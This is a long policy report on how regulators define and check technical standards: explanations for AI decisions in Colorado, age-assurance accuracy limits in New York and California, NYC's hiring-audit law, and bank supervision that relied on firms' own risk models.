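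The August draft leaves an odd gap for loans. Under the statute, a federal credit notice is enough only if it "also satisfies" Colorado's own requirements, the first of which is a plain-language account of the system's role. The draft would have the lender add the link and the rights, but not that account. A customer whose overdue card debt goes to collections, where the lender sends no federal notice, would get the full account, including how the system and any human reviewers contributed and any score that was a principal reason.

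The refused borrower might still learn the score by asking for it. According to Crenshaw, the October draft counts scores and other inferences as personal data that a company must hand over on request. The Chamber fears that people could use them to work out how a lender's model operates. Someone could learn very little from one score, but a fraudster who submits hundreds of slightly different applications could learn a good deal, so the worry is reasonable for fraud models. The statute already exempts disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud prevention programmes.

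The Chamber also argues that several provisions go beyond the statute. The attorney general's strongest answer is that legislators wanted rules to clarify the "specific elements" of these notices and ensure that people get "meaningful and understandable information". But the statute requires companies to describe the decision and the system's role, and does not expressly mention principal reasons. A court could regard the reasons as part of any meaningful description, or as a new duty that the department created.

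Consumer groups want stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two others in urging them and testified at the public hearing on 26 October. At the same hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes and more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The department can still change the text before it adopts a final version.

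### Readable and faithful explanations

An explanation is readable if its audience can understand it, and faithful if it names what moved the model's output. The loan notice could easily be one without the other. Suppose an investigator reruns the model on the refused application, changing only the length of employment from one year to ten, and the score rises from 54 to 55. Halving the applicant's debts instead raises it to 68. A notice that gave length of employment as the main reason would be readable but not faithful, and would lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

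Changing one factor at a time doesn't always work either. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has a short job history or high debts, and this applicant has both. Fixing either one alone would change nothing, so neither would appear to matter. A common alternative, Shapley values, averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be introduced, and would assign the two factors equal responsibility here. That seems fair as an account of the refusal, but an applicant who reads it and pays off only the debts will be refused again. There may be no single faithful list of reasons. If so, a regulator has to choose what the list is for, as the Federal Reserve did to some extent with scorecards.

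Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warns employers that they won't be able to use a hiring tool if its vendor cannot supply the principal reasons behind an individual output. This demand may be easy to meet on paper, because a vendor can add reason-generating software to almost any model and use a language model to turn the reasons into friendly prose at any reading level. Clear writing used to take a company some effort. It now takes almost none, and it proves very little about how the model produced its output. The draft rule therefore depends on the word "accurately" and on someone being able to check that the reasons are accurate.

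California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January, require more in one respect. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they entitle people to learn how a system processed their information to generate its output, including the parameters and the output itself. This gives a determined applicant more information, but few applicants could tell whether it was true. Even trained professionals struggle to judge this, which matters when the Food and Drug Administration asks whether doctors can review the basis of a program's advice.

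Colorado's department could already check readability by running every notice through the Flesch formula for free, and it could pay for a test on a few dozen people. Checking faithfulness requires the model, the applicant's data and someone who knows how to run the model on that data. The attorney general can demand evidence in an investigation and could hire an expert. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle in an investigation because the lender would show its model to an investigator rather than the public.

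Some false explanations could be spotted without examining the model. If a lender cites a short job history but the applicant has worked at the same place for 20 years, a clerk could spot the problem. An investigator could also collect a thousand notices and check whether people with very different finances all got the same two reasons. These checks would catch a careless lender but miss a reason that is plausible and wrong.

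To catch that, an expert would have to rerun the version of the model that made the decision. The statute requires companies to keep, for three years, records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance," which may include version identifiers and change logs. It doesn't expressly require them to keep the old model in working order. A lender that updates its model every month could have replaced it a dozen times before an investigator asks about a refused loan.

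## How have agencies defined "commercially reasonable" and similar technical terms?

Checking whether software can tell a child from an adult is much easier than checking whether a lender gave the true reason for refusing a loan, because a tester can show the software a few thousand people of known ages and count its mistakes. Deciding how many mistakes the law allows is harder. Legislatures often set that limit only with the phrase "commercially reasonable", which New York's attorney general has now defined with a set of percentages.

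### A phrase from business law

A lender that seizes a borrower's truck must resell it in a commercially reasonable way. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind most state business law, selling the truck as truck dealers normally do is enough. Judges therefore look at what the trade does and what the alternatives cost. An industry's habits are a fair guide to getting a good price for a truck, because dealers want good prices, but they are a worse guide to protecting children on social media, because a company that checks ages strictly may lose users.

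Ordinary negligence law gives judges more freedom to find an industry's usual practice inadequate. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind. That argument is weaker against a company that only has to be commercially reasonable.

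Suppose vendors sell a filter that stops 90 per cent of attempts to get bioweapons advice from an AI model, while a university lab has built one that stops 99 per cent. A developer that buys the first is probably acting in a commercially reasonable way. Once a vendor sells the second at a similar price, the developer probably has to switch, even though the law hasn't changed. If no vendor sells it, the duty stays at 90 per cent. Either way, nobody in government has decided whether letting through one attempt in ten is acceptable.

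### New York's percentages

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, restricts what it calls addictive feeds, which use data about a user to choose what to show next. Without a parent's consent, platforms may not show these feeds to anyone under 18 or send minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. Platforms therefore need to know which users are adults. The legislature told the attorney general to identify "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" of finding out, according to Biometric Update's *New York’s proposed age assurance rules ‘clearest and smartest’ to emerge*.

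Findings in a New York State Senate bill describe a flexible standard that depends on a company's size, money and technical skill, and on the cost and effectiveness of the available techniques. On that reading, a large platform might owe its users a better check than a start-up does.

Attorney General Letitia James's office asked for information in August 2024, published a draft in September 2025 and issued final rules on 28 July 2026, according to the official announcement in News Photos Features' *NYS Governor Hochul, AG James Announce Safe for Kids Act Rules*. The rules and the Act take effect on 25 January 2027, and each violation can cost a company up to $5,000. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the final limits on how often a method may mistake a minor for an adult:

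| Real age of the minor | Highest permitted error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

New York's rules require an age-checking method to detect at least 98 per cent of attempts to cheat it. A platform may estimate age from a selfie or voice recording, infer it from records linked to an email address or phone number, or verify it from official identification, but at least one method must not require a government ID. An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year, as ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains.

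The limits in the table don't count inconclusive results. This would be a large loophole by itself, because a platform may presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other knowledge that the user is a minor. The rules therefore require at least one of the platform's methods to meet a "total accuracy minimum", which counts inconclusive results as errors. Suppose a method checks 1,000 17-year-olds, passes 100 of them as adults and gives inconclusive results for another 80. It meets the ordinary limit, but its combined error rate of 18 per cent is too high for the total accuracy minimum, so the platform must also offer a method that meets it.

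James's office also had to define which platforms the Act covers. The statute applies where addictive feeds are a "significant portion" of the service, and the office set the threshold at 20 per cent of the time monthly active users spend on the platform, measured over any six months (Inside Privacy gives the full test). NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, complains in *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that no platform can measure this in advance. But a platform can track its own running total and could start preparing if it reached 19 per cent.

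### Where the numbers came from

The attorney general based the case for feasibility on products already on the market. The 2025 notice said that vendors offered "a robust variety of products that perform at a high accuracy rate" and already served many of the largest platforms. The official announcement says the office drew on public comments, "industry research" and its own experience.

The error limits also reflect what the technology can do. They allow more than seven times as many errors at 17 as at 15, a difference the office would have had little reason to accept based only on evidence about harm. Age software has much more difficulty distinguishing a 17-year-old from an adult, and the NYC Health Department (2025) praised the tiers for reflecting this. It also warned that the rules will work only if enough vendors can meet them.

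However, the office's 15 per cent limit is stricter than existing software can meet if anyone it estimates to be 18 or over is treated as an adult. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has tested programs that estimate age from a face. Rescorla and Cooper (2025), in *KGI Comments New York SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Dec 2025*, point out that even the best had more than a 25 per cent chance of estimating a 17-year-old to be 18 or over.

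Vendors can get under the limit by raising the pass mark, for example by accepting only people who look at least 21. This keeps out more 17-year-olds but also turns away young adults. In an Australian government trial that Rescorla and Cooper cite, the face check from Yoti, a British vendor, wrongly rejected 53 per cent of 18-year-olds, 32 per cent of 20-year-olds and nobody aged 22 or over.

A rejected adult can try another method if the platform offers one. By the same comment's figures, an email check rejects about 18 per cent of women aged 18 to 24, and 15 per cent of people aged 18 or 19 have no valid photo ID. If failures were independent, about one 18-year-old woman in ten would fail both the face and email checks, and 1.4 per cent would fail both and have no valid photo ID. The real figures are probably higher, since someone with few online records is also more likely to lack a driving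 licence.

The rules set no limit on how many adults a platform may reject. James's office argued that no limit was needed because platforms want adults to get through. Rescorla and Cooper reply that each extra method of checking age costs money and complicates the service, so a platform may prefer to lose some adult users. They proposed capping the share of adults who fail every method on offer. The final rules require testers to measure wrongful rejections and platforms to hear appeals, but they include no such cap, as Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* confirms.

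Vendors had a lot of influence. Their trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association, advised the office in October 2024 to favour products audited against two international standards, IEEE 2089.1 and ISO 27566 (AVPA 2024). Both standards appeared in the draft a year later. Yoti's chief executive called the draft "by far the clearest and smartest" set of age-checking rules. NetChoice objects that the attorney general's press release quotes three organisations praising the rules and that all three profit from the services the rules require.

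The vendors sell to the regulated companies, which opposed the rules, so this isn't capture in the usual sense. NetChoice has its own interest, since platforms will pay the costs. But an office that learns what is feasible mainly from vendors is likely to hear that a lot is feasible, and less likely to hear from them that the whole approach is a mistake. Biometric Update's *AVPA, academics, advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech* reports that nearly 400 scientists and academics have argued in an open letter that it is.

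### What commenters disputed

The percentages did not change between the draft and the final rules, despite objections from several sources. The computer industry association CCIA (2025) called the error limits and the 98 per cent detection rate infeasible, and predicted that platforms would protect themselves by classifying too many adults as minors. Vendors say they can meet the targets. Both have a financial interest, and the annual tests should show who was right, although no platform has had to comply yet.

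Rescorla and Cooper had a better objection to the detection rate, which is that it depends on which tricks the tester tries. Suppose a face check catches 99.5 per cent of printed photographs but only 60 per cent of deepfakes. If 3 per cent of the test attacks are deepfakes, the check catches 98.3 per cent overall and passes. If 10 per cent are, it catches 95.6 per cent and fails. When no recognised standard exists, the draft had testers weight attacks by how common they are, which gave testers a lot of discretion. Some tricks don't involve faces. A teenager can use a virtual private network to appear to be in New Jersey, and a platform that tries to detect this may have to collect precise location data from everyone. The two experts suggested requiring "appropriate steps" against the most common tricks instead, but New York kept the numerical requirement.

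The draft also contained a technical mistake. It required "statistically significant" test results from a sample calculated with New York's population as a baseline. Statistical significance is used to test hypotheses and makes no sense for a single error rate. The precision of a measured error rate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the state's population. The tester needs a margin of error at a stated level of confidence. For children under eight, the youngest group, the limit was 0.1 per cent. A test of 3,000 of these children that finds no errors shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is within that limit, while an error-free test of 300 shows only that it is no higher than 1 per cent. Any statistician could have corrected the sentence in an afternoon, so the office seems to have been short of that particular skill.

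The city's health department asked for limits that apply separately by sex and ethnicity, but the final limits vary only by age. A method that wrongly passes 10 per cent of 17-year-old boys and 19 per cent of 17-year-old girls therefore meets the limit, because its average is about 14.5 per cent. CCIA cites NIST's finding that such errors are generally more common for women. The department and the Knight-Georgetown experts also wanted the test results published, but under the final rules only the companies, their auditors and the attorney general will have them. Parents won't be able to use the results to compare platforms, and researchers won't be able to use them to check whether a limit was set in the wrong place.

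James's office removed much of the flexibility in "commercially reasonable" by fixing the numbers. A platform can no longer argue that 15 per cent is too expensive for a company of its size. A small platform might say this contradicts the legislature's findings. If better software arrives, the numbers won't tighten until the attorney general's office notices and amends the rule.

### The same phrase in California, Colorado and Congress

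California's attorney general is writing rules for a similar law, SB 976, whose age-check duty begins on 1 January 2027. The draft also calls for "commercially reasonable and technically feasible" methods, but sets no figures like New York's. A method must be "reasonably effective" at identifying minors and produce measurable results. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* says this leaves companies free to adopt methods that don't exist yet.

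The draft does rule out some practices. A platform can't rely on users declaring their own age, or on payment methods that minors can use. It must take reasonable measures against error rates that differ between demographic groups, which is close to what New York City's health department wanted. It must also publish a report with figures on how well its methods identify minors. California's draft sets no minimum standard for those results, whereas New York sets one but keeps the results private.

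The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) is a bill that would require companies to verify that every user of an AI companion is an adult. An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a friendship or another emotional relationship. The bill lists several acceptable methods, including a verified ID and age information from a bank or an app store, then adds "any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether a user is an adult". The original text required such a method to do so "reliably and accurately". The version that the Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026 dropped those words and requires only "reasonable certainty".

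| | New York, final rules | California, draft rules | GUARD Act, May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy required | Error limits for each age group | "Reasonably effective" | "Reasonable certainty" |
| Inconclusive check | Platform may presume an adult if all its methods fail to decide | No feed without parental consent | No access until the company verifies the user |
| Testing | Yearly, by an accredited outside body | By the company, which describes how | Not specified |
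| Publication of results | Not required | Required | Not required |

A face check that passes a quarter of 17-year-olds as adults would fail in New York. In California, publishing that figure would embarrass the company, and the attorney general could argue that the check wasn't reasonably effective. Under the GUARD Act, nobody would know in advance whether the check complied. The US attorney general could issue regulations, but the committee added that none may impose a requirement "not expressly authorized" by the Act. A company could argue strongly that this forbids a numerical limit. It would also have only 180 days to comply and face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, so it would probably buy whatever its competitors were buying. That would let vendors set the national standard, and a court may well accept it.

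Colorado also has a chatbot law, HB 26-1263. The attorney general is writing the rules for it in the same proceeding as the state's rules on explaining automated decisions, so one office has to work out what both laws require of companies by the start of 2027.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, shows what can happen when a definition depends on facts that only the company can see. An employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the previous year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. But the law applies only if the tool's output "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human discretion, a phrase the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to define.

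In its final rule of April 2023, the department limited the phrase to three situations: the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's judgement.

Under the rule, a program that ranks 2,000 applicants from best to worst may not count as substantially assisting a recruiter, though most people would probably say it does. An employer that gives the score a weight of 33 per cent, an interview 34 per cent and work experience 33 per cent is not covered by the law. Many recruiters don't use weights and instead read down the list until they have enough people to interview. The employer then decides whether the ranking counted for more than any other factor.

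In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents a job applicant should be able to find. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell these cases from a violation. The study therefore shows that the law produced very little transparency, but it can't show how many companies violated it.

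The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit gives better evidence about enforcement. The department relied on complaints and received only two in about two years. When the auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters did not reach the right place. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies.

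The narrow definition can't explain that difference, because the department and the auditors applied the same rule to the same companies. A shortage of technical experts can't explain much of it either, since someone without technical training can check whether a website contains an audit and a notice. The department would have needed experts to judge the quality of an audit, and the auditors criticised it for not drawing on the city's technology office.

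Still, the definition made enforcement harder. An inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website has to establish how the employer weighs the score before alleging a violation. If the definition had covered any tool whose output affects who gets an interview, a missing audit would have been much more suspicious. The department could also have presumed that the score mattered, as Colorado's revised draft does. It is uncertain how much a broader rule would have achieved. The department received two complaints and missed most of the apparent problems in front of it, and it would probably have missed them under a better definition too.

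The city council shares the blame, since it wrote "substantially" into the law and never required employers to report which tools they use. Candidates are supposed to learn about a tool from the employer's notice, so an employer that sends no notice is also unlikely to face a complaint. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. They can accrue daily, to more than $500,000 in a year, but they deter only employers who expect someone to check.

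Even full compliance with Local Law 144 would not have made the tools fair, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio. The department defined how auditors calculate this ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 20 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.5. An employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool, unless someone sues under ordinary discrimination law.

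## What happened when financial regulators relied on banks' expertise?

Bank regulators have relied on companies' own numbers far more heavily than New York City's hiring law does. They have let banks estimate their own risks, then used the estimates to decide how much capital each bank needs. Capital is money from a bank's shareholders, and it absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything. Since borrowers eventually repay their loans or default, researchers could later check how accurate some of the estimates were.

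### The SEC and five investment banks

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities firms, let large investment banks use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital their brokerage subsidiaries had to hold. Five firms without another main regulator joined the voluntary programme: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They got more favourable capital treatment and a supervisor for the whole group, which they needed to avoid restrictions in the EU.

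In return, each parent company had to keep capital of at least 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The firms' own models helped to determine this total, so the 10 per cent minimum was less specific than it looks. Each parent company also needed a documented risk-management system and "sufficient" liquidity, meaning enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured loans.

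The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that about 13 staff monitored the firms, in teams of three per firm, and seven inspected them. Bear Stearns alone had nearly $400 billion of assets. The monitors relied mainly on meetings, informal discussions and the firms' filings. The SEC approved four of the five firms before it had finished inspecting them, and its staff let the firms' internal auditors do risk-system work that the rule had assigned to outside auditors.

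Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 while meeting its capital and liquidity requirements. At the start of the month it had $21 billion of liquid assets and was required to have $5 billion. Within days, lenders refused to lend to it even against good collateral, which the SEC's liquidity test had assumed would not happen. Since November 2006, Bear Stearns had been planning for a scenario closer to this, using a 60-day analysis of its cash and trying to get lenders to commit in advance. The firm's staff knew that the SEC's test was unrealistic, but the SEC never used that knowledge to improve the requirement.

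Ignorance explains only part of this failure. The SEC's monitors knew that Bear Stearns was borrowing heavily, that its mortgage holdings had exceeded its own internal limits, and that its risk managers had at times lacked expertise in mortgages. They often discussed such risks without making the firm reduce them. The inspector general's expert found no sign that they had pressed the firm to raise more capital before March 2008. The audit concluded that they behaved as though they had no mandate to do so while its capital ratio stayed above 10 per cent, a problem that hiring more monitors would not have fixed.

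Officials disagree about how far the programme caused the collapse. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, said the firm was well capitalised and blamed a run on it. A former director of the division that ran the programme blamed "inadequate net capital" and the lack of limits on debt. The SEC Office of Inspector General made no finding on the cause, but thought that low capital could have frightened lenders away.

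The strongest criticism of the SEC is that it took on responsibility for the whole group and then set no limit on the group's borrowing. Critics more often say that it abolished a limit on debt of 15 times capital and that the firms then borrowed more than 30 times theirs, which is too simple. The old rules let brokers choose between the 15-to-1 limit and a different test based on what customers owed them. The rules also applied to the broker, while the ratio of 33 to 1 at Bear Stearns was for the whole group. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported that several of the firms had been at least as indebted in the late 1990s.

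American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* recounts that Cox ended the programme that September, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". By then Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the other two were becoming bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. But banks with larger and more experienced supervisors also failed or needed rescuing in 2008, so the SEC's small staff can't be the whole explanation.

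### How Basel II turned a prediction into capital

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees on international banking standards, gave many more banks a similar choice. Under its Basel II standard, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could keep using fixed risk categories or estimate the risk of each loan with its own models. Supervisors had to approve the models, which had to produce "reasonably accurate and consistent" estimates.

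Suppose a bank lends a company €10 million without collateral. Under the fixed categories, the bank normally needs capital of 8 per cent of the loan, or €800,000, however safe the company is. Under the model-based approach, the bank first estimates the chance that the company will default within a year, say 0.38 per cent. The Basel formula raises this to about 8.3 per cent, the chance of default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. It then subtracts the original 0.38 per cent, because the bank should already have provided for ordinary losses. The formula multiplies the difference by 45 per cent, the share of a defaulted loan that the bank is assumed to lose under the simpler version of the approach. Finally, it increases the result by about 45 per cent to adjust for the loan's length and apply a general scaling factor. The bank therefore needs capital of 5.19 per cent of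 the loan, or €519,000.

If the company's true chance of default is 0.54 per cent, the bank should hold €609,000 of capital against the loan. If it lowers its estimate by 0.16 percentage points, it needs €90,000 less, and nobody can tell from one loan that the estimate was wrong.

### What German borrowers did

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared banks' default predictions with actual defaults in Germany from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 mostly large ones adopted the model-based approach. They moved their loans to it in stages as supervisors approved the models, so for several years the same bank made some predictions that determined its capital requirements and others that didn't.

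The predictions that didn't affect capital were about right in the first year and slightly too pessimistic after that, while those that did were too low in every year. When two banks lent to the same company in the same year, the prediction that counted towards capital was 22 to 29 per cent lower than the one that didn't. Comparing predictions about the same company matters because Germany went through a recession in this period, which could have made any forecast look too optimistic but would have affected both banks' predictions.

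Behn and colleagues divided the model-based loans into four equal groups according to the predicted chance of default:

| Predicted chance of default | Actual defaults, as a multiple of the prediction | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from predictions | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
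| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The predictions were least accurate for the supposedly safest loans, where a small reduction in the predicted default rate lowers required capital the most. Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' required capital for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

Banks charged higher interest on the loans with the more optimistic predictions, even when lending to the same company in the same year, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risk for the same borrower than better-capitalised banks. Some of the optimism may have been unintentional. The bank whose model predicts the least risk for a company tends to offer it the best terms and win its business, so a bank ends up with borrowers whose risk it has underestimated. This fits the finding that the problem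 lay mainly in new loans, but it doesn't easily explain the higher interest rates.

Supervisors made banks use a model internally for three years before approving it, and delayed models that performed poorly. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them, and supervisors had to check hundreds of models during the same period. They also examined each model separately, which made errors harder to detect. If a model predicts a default rate of 0.06 per cent for a portfolio of 200 loans and the true rate is 0.53 per cent, there is still about a one in three chance that nobody defaults in the first year and the model appears accurate. The researchers could pool nearly 238,000 loan records and compare them with interest rates, which supervisors did not see.

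Behn and colleagues think the evidence is consistent with supervisors being either overstretched or captured by the banks. Large banks gained from the new approach, and those using it expanded their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. But the largest banks that used models understated default risk less than the rest did, which would be surprising if they had captured the regulator.

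### Was it worse where supervision was weaker?

In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013) studied 115 banks in 21 countries between 2004 and 2010. After supervisors approved a bank's models, its ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by an average of 2.9 percentage points, from a typical level of 51.5 per cent. That was enough to raise an average bank's capital ratio from 10.57 to 11.21 per cent without any new capital.

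Reported risk fell more among weakly capitalised banks, in countries with weaker requirements for outside audits, and where supervisors had more model-using banks to oversee. A fall could be innocent if the old categories had overstated the risk, but an honest modelling error should not depend on how good the country's auditors are. The number of model-using banks is only a rough measure of how stretched supervisors were, since a country with many such banks may also have more supervisors. The study therefore also used the number of supervisors per bank. Mariathasan and Merrouche describe all their estimates as consistent with stronger supervision reducing under-reporting.

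Before they failed, banks still using the fixed categories reported rising risk, as they should have, but weakly capitalised banks with approved models reported falling risk. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude in *Capital adequacy and hidden risk* that once supervisors had approved the models, it became much harder to tell safe banks from risky ones by their risk-weighted assets.

Some evidence also supports the banks' models. Europe Economics' *Uses and abuses of modelling adjustments*, which a banking trade body commissioned, cites a Basel Committee estimate that genuine differences in risk explain 75 per cent of the variation in credit risk weights. According to a VoxEU column on European corporate lending, internal ratings captured the rise in credit risk between 2008 and 2014. These findings are compatible with the German ones, because a model can rank borrowers correctly and still understate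 the risk of all of them. In Germany, the models used to determine capital ranked borrowers slightly better than the other models did.

In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement. Once the limit is fully in force, the bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give. If the limit applied to the €10 million loan alone, the bank would need at least €580,000 in capital, whatever its model predicted. A supervisor can enforce this limit without understanding the model. But a bank with very safe loans must hold more capital than those loans need, so it has less reason to prefer them.

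### The Volcker Rule and a trader's purpose

The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, depends on a bank's reason for making a trade, which supervisors can't count as they can loan defaults. The rule bans banks from trading for their own profit but lets them act as market makers, which buy and hold securities so that customers can trade when they want to. A market maker's activities must not exceed its customers' "reasonably expected near term demands".

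Suppose a trading desk holds $200 million of one company's bonds, and its customers bought $30 million of them last week. The desk may be expecting a large order from a pension fund, or it may be betting that the price will rise. Either way, it makes money if the price rises, and the trader can say the bonds are meant for customers. The regulator has to decide how much inventory is reasonable, and most of the evidence about customer demand comes from the desk.

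Five agencies had to write the rule together. They had economists, and some had examiners working inside the largest banks, so they were far better equipped than a new AI office. They still asked the public more than a thousand questions in their October 2011 proposal, which suggests they were unsure where to draw the line.

*Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), by the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, examines who tried to influence the regulators before that proposal appeared. The public sent about 8,000 letters to the council of regulators preparing an initial study, but the great majority were copies of a form letter. Financial companies, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for about 93 per cent of the meetings that agencies recorded on the subject. The letters showed officials how angry people were about the banks, but gave them very little help with measuring demand for bonds.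 Krawiec's counts show who had access, but they do not establish that the agencies were lenient, because an agency that needed trading data would have met the banks often even if it intended to be strict with them.

The agencies issued the final rule in December 2013, more than two years after the statutory deadline. A trading desk had to base its inventory on a "demonstrable analysis" of past customer demand, current holdings and market conditions. Banks with large trading operations had to report measures such as how fast their inventory turned over and how much of their trading was with customers. The rule also presumed that a bank was trading for itself if it held a position for less than 60 days, unless the bank could show otherwise.

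The rule was more specific than the statute, but it set no number for reasonable demand. A single number would have made little sense because dealers may sell a popular government bond within minutes and an obscure company's bond after several months. Banks complained about the cost of proving what each trading desk was for.

Since 2019, the agencies have presumed that a desk meets the demand standard if it sets internal limits designed to reflect that demand and stays within them. Regulators can review the limits and rebut the presumption. The agencies also dropped the 60-day presumption and some of the reporting in 2019. Nine years after the statute, banks were again making the first estimate of what "reasonably expected" meant, much as developers largely set the terms of their own frameworks under New York's RAISE Act. The difference is that bank examiners can reject a limit if they can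 tell it is too generous.

The measured results of the Volcker Rule are mixed. Bao, O'Hara and Zhou, in *The Volcker Rule and Corporate Bond Market Making in Times of Stress* (2018), found that recently downgraded bonds became harder to trade after the rule, because the dealers it covered did less market making and other dealers only partly replaced them. The rule therefore changed what banks did and left their customers somewhat worse off. It is harder to tell whether the rule made banks safer, because the trading data they report are confidential. In 2017 the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank $19.7 million for weaknesses in its Volcker compliance programme. For that, inspectors had to find poor controls, which is much easier than proving that a trader had the wrong purpose.

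### A number in guidance

Examiners can also act against any "unsafe or unsound" banking practice, a very open-ended legal standard. In March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on lending to companies already heavily in debt. Under the guidance, debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation "raises concerns" in most industries. A company earning $100 million a year that owed $650 million would exceed that threshold.

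The agencies had plenty of capacity for this job. Their examiners already reviewed a sample of large shared loans every year, and dividing debt by earnings is easy. But banks could reasonably be unsure whether debt of six times earnings was a firm limit or a level that called for discussion, and how to count earnings that a borrower hoped to achieve. In November 2014, the agencies published answers to common questions and made it clearer that they expected banks to change.

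Kim, Plosser and Santos, in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2018), found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after these clarifications. The original text had included a number, but banks responded only after supervisors showed how they would use it. An agency that publishes guidance but has nobody to follow it up should expect the guidance to have less effect.

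Much of the lending then moved to firms that the guidance did not cover. Kim, Plosser and Santos did not find that these firms had laxer lending standards, but found that they borrowed more from banks afterwards, possibly to fund the new loans, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks. AI laws that apply only to companies above a revenue threshold could have a similar effect if large developers leave risky work to smaller companies and then buy the results.

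The guidance also ran into legal trouble because banks treated it as binding. In October 2017 the GAO concluded that it was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so the agencies should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. A few months later, the OCC's head told banks that they could go beyond the guidance if they lent prudently. The OCC and the FDIC withdrew it in December 2025. Companies are more likely to argue that guidance should have been a rule when it is effective at changing their behaviour.

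### SR 11-7 and the models it now leaves out

Regulators can also require someone at the bank to judge its models instead of judging every model themselves. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It covered any model whose errors could hurt the bank, from credit scoring to bond pricing. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

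The central idea of the Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance on model risk was "effective challenge". A bank should have people look for a model's faults and compare its output with what later happens. Those people should understand the model, be independent of its builders and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. An examiner can then ask who challenged the model, what they found and what the bank did about it. This needs less expertise than rebuilding the model, though an examiner who can't follow the technical argument may accept a weak challenge. Examiners should look for the kinds of weaknesses the SEC's monitors had noticed at Bear Stearns, where risk managers were short-staffed, reviewed mortgage models late and sat so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt.

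In April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the comparison with real outcomes. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion of assets. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance, but examiners can still act if they establish that poor management of a model has led to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. This avoids the problem that the leveraged lending guidance had, but gives examiners less to enforce.

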